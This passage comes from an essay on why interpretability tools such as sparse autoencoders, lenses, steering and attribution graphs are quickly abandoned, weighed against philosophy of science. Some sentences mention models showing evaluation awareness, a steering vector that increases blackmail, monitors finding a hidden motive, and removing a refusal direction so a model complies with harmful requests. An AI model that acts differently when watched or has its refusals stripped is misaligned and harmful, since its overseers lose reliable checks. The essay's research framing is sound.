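- It would need a list of tools and a rule for deciding whether an improved version, such as the J++ lens, counts as a new tool.
- Its sources would have to include blogs, forums and code. The map in *Mechanist* is a promising start, because it combines papers from OpenAlex, an open database, with blog posts, and sorts them by what they study, where they apply it and which method they use. Sorting by method could bring together tools that have different names. Someone would still have to record what each tool ran on.
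- Experts from both research communities would have to look for rediscoveries that nobody cited.
- Developers would have to estimate how long their tool took to make and how long it would have taken without the earlier one. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed that thousands of authors will answer questions about individual references, though nobody knows how accurately people can judge work they never had to do.

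Laboratories could make the last of these estimates more reliable by recording the hours they spend on each new tool as they go. They could also occasionally have two similar teams build the same tool, one with access to the earlier code and weights and one without. This comparison would be expensive for a large dictionary but practical for a new lens or probe.

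## Whether fast turnover is healthy exploration or a sign of missing foundations

Researchers may stop using tools because they are trying ideas quickly and dropping the bad ones, or because they can't agree on what a good tool should find. The models they study also keep changing, and a new method usually earns more credit than a repair to an old one. Any of these could cause fast turnover, so even an exact loss rate wouldn't explain why it happens. But they lead to different predictions about which tools disappear and when.

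### Cheap trials

Under the optimistic explanation, most new ideas fail, nobody can predict which will succeed, and a short trial usually exposes a failure. If so, researchers should try many ideas and abandon most of them. They face what decision theorists call the explore-exploit trade-off, because looking for a better option leaves less time to use the best one found so far.

Google DeepMind defends its two-week limit on exploratory projects by arguing that it is easy to persevere with a great idea but hard to find out which ideas are great. After two weeks, a team that sees signs of progress can continue, but it should set a new deadline and extend only once if it still has no proxy task. A team that sees no progress can try another approach to the same problem, so work on a problem may continue through many changes of method.

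Some invented numbers show when the limit pays off. Suppose one idea in ten is good. In a year, a team can give 26 ideas two weeks each or two ideas six months each, and six months is always enough to recognize a good one. Then:

good ideas found = ideas tried × 0.1 × chance of recognizing a good one in time

| Chance of recognizing a good idea in two weeks | Found per year with a two-week limit | Found per year with a six-month limit |
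|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.56 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.2 |

The two policies do equally well at about 8%. This calculation leaves out the time needed to develop good ideas and treats them all as equally valuable. If the slow ones are worth far more, the comparison shifts in favor of patience. Google DeepMind accepts that this may be true of basic science and says members of its team disagree about how much weight to give it. It still recommends more practical work, since it expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven science simply because they enjoy it.

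Christina Lu's team might not have found the assistant axis under a strict two-week limit. The team started from the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, and spent a month or two without a clear goal before coming across the direction. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started with proxy tasks. It thinks Jack Lindsey's group, which supervised the work, can work with looser rules because of its research taste and early access to new models.

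If turnover is healthy, most abandoned methods should have taken little work, their developers should be able to say why they failed, and a few others should stay in use for years. Concept ablation during finetuning fits this pattern. Its developers discarded several ideas, such as removing gradients in unwanted directions, while working on the same task. SAEs fit it badly because the field put a lot of work into them before finding out what they were good for.

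### Nobody agrees on what a feature is

The pessimistic explanation assumes that researchers can't compare two methods unless they agree on what both should find. Without that agreement, they can't show that a new method corrects an old one, and they may switch without knowing whether they have gained anything.

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the Gospel writer John and a password cracker, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Someone who defines a feature by its inputs will count two features there, while someone who defines it by its effect on the output will count one. A tool that reports two features and a tool that reports one could therefore both be working correctly.

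Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks don't split naturally into parts such as neurons and attention heads, and count weak theoretical foundations among the field's open problems. Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and David Bau, who favor different ways of doing research, all signed the paper, so the complaint doesn't come from a single camp. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) still suggested that the limits of neurons and SAE features might require rethinking the basic unit or turning to natural language.

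*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists the formal definition of a feature as an open question and names four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated:

- Features are directions in activation space.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network.
- Each one matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones.

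When a tool fails, any of these assumptions might be to blame. In the dispute over SAE probes, for example, Google DeepMind mainly blamed the SAEs, while Sam Marks suspected the assumption that classifiers improve when they use only a few understandable concepts. A theory of when each assumption holds would have made it easier to decide between these explanations.

Missing definitions also weaken the argument for short trials, which depends on recognizing a good idea quickly. Google DeepMind took up SAEs hoping they would give an interpretable account of any activation. It says that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little either way about whether this was possible. A two-week deadline can't help if six months of results don't clearly support or undermine the idea.

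If this explanation is right, we would expect expensive projects to run for a long time before anyone can tell whether they have failed. We would also expect different tests of the same method to give opposite results, and researchers to return to units they had rejected.

Tools may not have to wait for theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes AI assistants that make predictions about a model, which researchers could score without first agreeing on what a feature is.

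### Kuhn and Lakatos on young fields

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that before a field has a paradigm, or shared foundation, rival schools each start again from first principles. One of his examples is electricity in the early 18th century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. This confused period still produced a useful instrument. Some experimenters thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then helped unite the field.

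For Kuhn, a paradigm is primarily an impressive solution that other scientists copy, and they can share one without agreeing on definitions. By this standard, research on lenses is healthier than its theoretical disputes suggest. Researchers disagree about why the Jacobian lens works, but they copy its design and test their own versions on the same kind of problem, which is to find the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

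SAE research in 2024 also looked like what Kuhn called normal science, with many groups solving small puzzles by varying one recipe. But their main score had no clear connection to anything they wanted to do with SAEs, and a shared recipe isn't enough of a foundation if researchers can't tell which variations are better.

In a 1970 essay on research programs, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a whole series of theories. A program has a hard core of ideas that its supporters protect by adjusting other assumptions. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures.

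The hard core of SAE research is the idea that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Supporters have changed the penalty, the activation function and the dictionary size, mostly in response to known faults. Google DeepMind expected SAEs to improve both probes and steering against evaluation awareness, but simpler methods did better at both. Goodfire successfully used SAE probes to detect personal data, but even there the SAE did worse than a competing method when the data was only in English.

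But the program also led to a successful prediction. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they noticed features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that seemed to be active only for those it couldn't. If the model used these features to tell the two groups apart, changing them should change whether it answered. Steering with them made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers hadn't used refusals to find the features, so the search didn't guarantee this result.

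By Lakatos's standard, SAE research has been progressive at discovering things but closer to degenerating at making better classifiers. He also warned against declaring a program dead too soon. In 1815, William Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, but a century later chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Research on single neurons has revived in a similar way, but much faster.

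### The models changed

A tool can also become less useful because researchers have moved on to a different kind of model or behavior. Many older tools explain how a model chooses its next token, but current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and use other software before they answer.

Attribution graphs illustrate the problem because they trace effects through a single pass of the network, where every step is a continuous calculation. Between passes, the model picks a token at random, weighted by its scores. A small change in an activation usually leaves that choice the same, but occasionally it changes the token and everything after it, a jump that a gradient can't describe. If the answer comes after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a graph for the first token of the answer treats all 2,000 as fixed, although the decision that matters may have been made at any of them.

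New model behavior also creates demand for tools. People had predicted evaluation awareness for years, but according to Google DeepMind nobody observed more than minor cases before 2025. Steering against it therefore became useful even though the method had not changed much. The team also advises researchers to look for questions that few others have studied, and says it is much easier to have a large impact by working on reasoning models than on SAEs. That is probably good advice for each researcher, but if everyone follows it, people will leave older tools unfinished whether or not those tools were failing.

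There is some evidence that changing models shouldn't matter so much. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reviews studies in which different networks learned similar representations, with greater similarity in larger and better models. If this holds in general, many tools should need only modest repairs when moved to a new model. But the paper also cites a 2026 study that found the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

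If tools are replaced because models change, an abandoned tool should still work on the models it was made for, and its successor's advantage may disappear on those models. The Jacobian lens fits this well, since it did better than the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse on GPT-2. Changing models can't explain the disappointing results of SAE probes, because the ordinary probes that beat them ran on the same model.

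### What researchers get credit for

Leo Gao describes an incentive problem in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can think of, so they measure progress with weaker ones. Someone who moves to a stricter test may do a lot of work and end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than an earlier one, and few people want to write that paper. As a solution, Gao proposes that the field value rigor more.

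Google DeepMind sees a related bias in itself and others toward "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. Complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and the team says nobody will use an overly complicated one in production. Researchers also tend to abandon methods without saying so. A commenter thanked Nanda for publicly explaining his team's change of direction, because "most people pivot quietly". Other researchers then can't learn from the failure and may repeat it.

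If incentives drive turnover, a method should look better in the paper that introduces it than in other people's tests, and researchers should coin new names faster than they develop new capabilities. The unfairly weak neuron baseline in comparisons with SAEs fits this explanation. But Kantamneni's group published a study that undercut its own earlier enthusiasm for SAE probes, which is evidence against it.

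### The case that the search is hopeless

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are harsher in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think methods keep failing because researchers are looking for simple mechanisms in a system that doesn't have them. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, better definitions wouldn't help, and new bottom-up methods would keep disappointing.

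Their most interesting argument is that a leading model may be too complex to compress into a short explanation. Its weights take up terabytes, and people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to shrink by a factor of more than a billion. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

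Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the record, including feature visualization, saliency maps, SAEs, and a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to follow a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components did worse when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want funding to depend more on the track record than on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

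Chris Potts of Stanford disputes this kind of verdict in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that set a record on ImageNet. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, led to better designs for a rival to the transformer. These benefits are real, but they are gains in capability, and Hendrycks and Hiscott care mainly about safety.

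The compression argument is convincing against explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is much weaker against explaining one behavior, such as verb agreement, where about 100 neurons were enough, though the point about rare cases still applies. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, representation engineering, studies patterns across many neurons and has had some turnover too. In AxBench, its original method for finding directions steered worse than a simple difference between averages.

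### Could anyone have planned the telescope?

Other critics accept the goal of understanding but think practical deadlines will prevent it. In a reply to Google DeepMind's post, a commenter named Richard argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since the curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten.

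Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, tells a story that is more useful for judging whether tools accumulate. By 1600, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano were producing lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, ground his own lenses from Murano glass, and soon improved the magnification from 3 times to 20. Venice's senators doubled his salary because the instrument could show them distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and found the moons of Jupiter.

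The practical trade supplied the glass and the lenses, so the story also supports the pragmatists. One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo was not idly curious and had long been thinking about the major scientific questions of his time, and Bau revised the post to say more about this. Copernicus had claimed that the Earth moves around the Sun, and the moons mattered because they bore on that claim. Interpretability researchers can already look wherever they like inside a network, but they have fewer theories precise enough for a surprising observation to count against them.

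### Pragmatists and ambitious researchers

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh thinks the compromise between understanding and usefulness is unstable. Working with activations takes more effort than only writing prompts, but both are judged by whether they improve a metric. Methods that improve it survive whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Over time, people stop recognizing any other kind of progress.

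yogesh uses natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, so they explain little, and the description may include thoughts the model never had, so they might fail as safety monitors too. The first criticism is fair. The second is too pessimistic about their use in audits, where they helped agents find a hidden motive.

Google DeepMind's team answers that a practical task can also test understanding. For example, if refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests, and it does. The team asks for predictions about behavior because predictions about interpretability concepts are too easy to satisfy. It considers a steering vector that increases blackmail better evidence than an SAE feature whose examples merely look like evaluation awareness. This addresses much of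 yogesh's worry, as long as researchers are allowed to keep working on predictions that have no immediate use.

Gao defends full understanding partly by comparing it to software debugging. A programmer can print a few values and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger and discover several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. His position allows for compounding even if today's tools never work on the largest models, because researchers could use what they learn from small models to design better tools.

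A skeptical commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty, the commenter argued, would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. If Gao would settle for an answer that was more reliable but not certain, the commenter didn't see why the approach should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

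Google DeepMind can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and wants it to remain one of several that researchers pursue. It thinks networks have some clear structure, which explains the main causes of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. If so, tools could keep getting better at explaining the clear structure without ever coming close to full understanding.

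The two sides disagree less about feedback than their slogans suggest. One of Gao's preferred tests is also a measurable task. It replaces a network's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues' simulations of single neurons were a weaker version of this test, and their success suggests that progress on it is possible, at least one neuron at a time.

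### Which explanation fits which tool

| Tool | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | The basic method lasted for a decade | healthy exploration: a cheap survivor |
| Saliency maps | Researchers disputed the tests, and one rejected method came back | missing foundations |
| Steering | The arithmetic stayed the same while its uses multiplied | healthy exploration and changing models |
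| SAEs | Years of costly redesign came before the practical tests | missing foundations, probably made worse by incentives |
| Attribution graphs | They explain single tokens, while models now reason at length | changing models |
| Lenses | New versions kept the old design and improved on similar tests | healthy exploration |
| Verbalizers and investigator agents | They became practical as language models improved | changing models |
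| Individual neurons | Researchers rejected them and later returned | missing foundations |

These judgments rest on a handful of cases, and better records would make it possible to test them. For each abandoned method, a study could find out how many months people spent on it and why they said they stopped. If most of the trials were short and ended for clear reasons, that would suggest healthy exploration.

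To test whether foundations are missing, several groups could adopt one definition of a feature and use it to compare the same methods. If they then agreed on which methods were better, the lack of a shared definition was probably a large part of the problem. If they still disagreed, the cause might be a bad definition or noisy measurements, which Chanin found in SAE benchmarks.

Rerunning an abandoned tool on both an old model and a new one would show how much the change of models matters. The effect of incentives is harder to isolate, but journals could accept some studies before anyone knows the results, as journals in psychology and medicine sometimes do. If researchers who were offered that option kept working on older tools for longer, the need for impressive results had probably been pushing them to move on.
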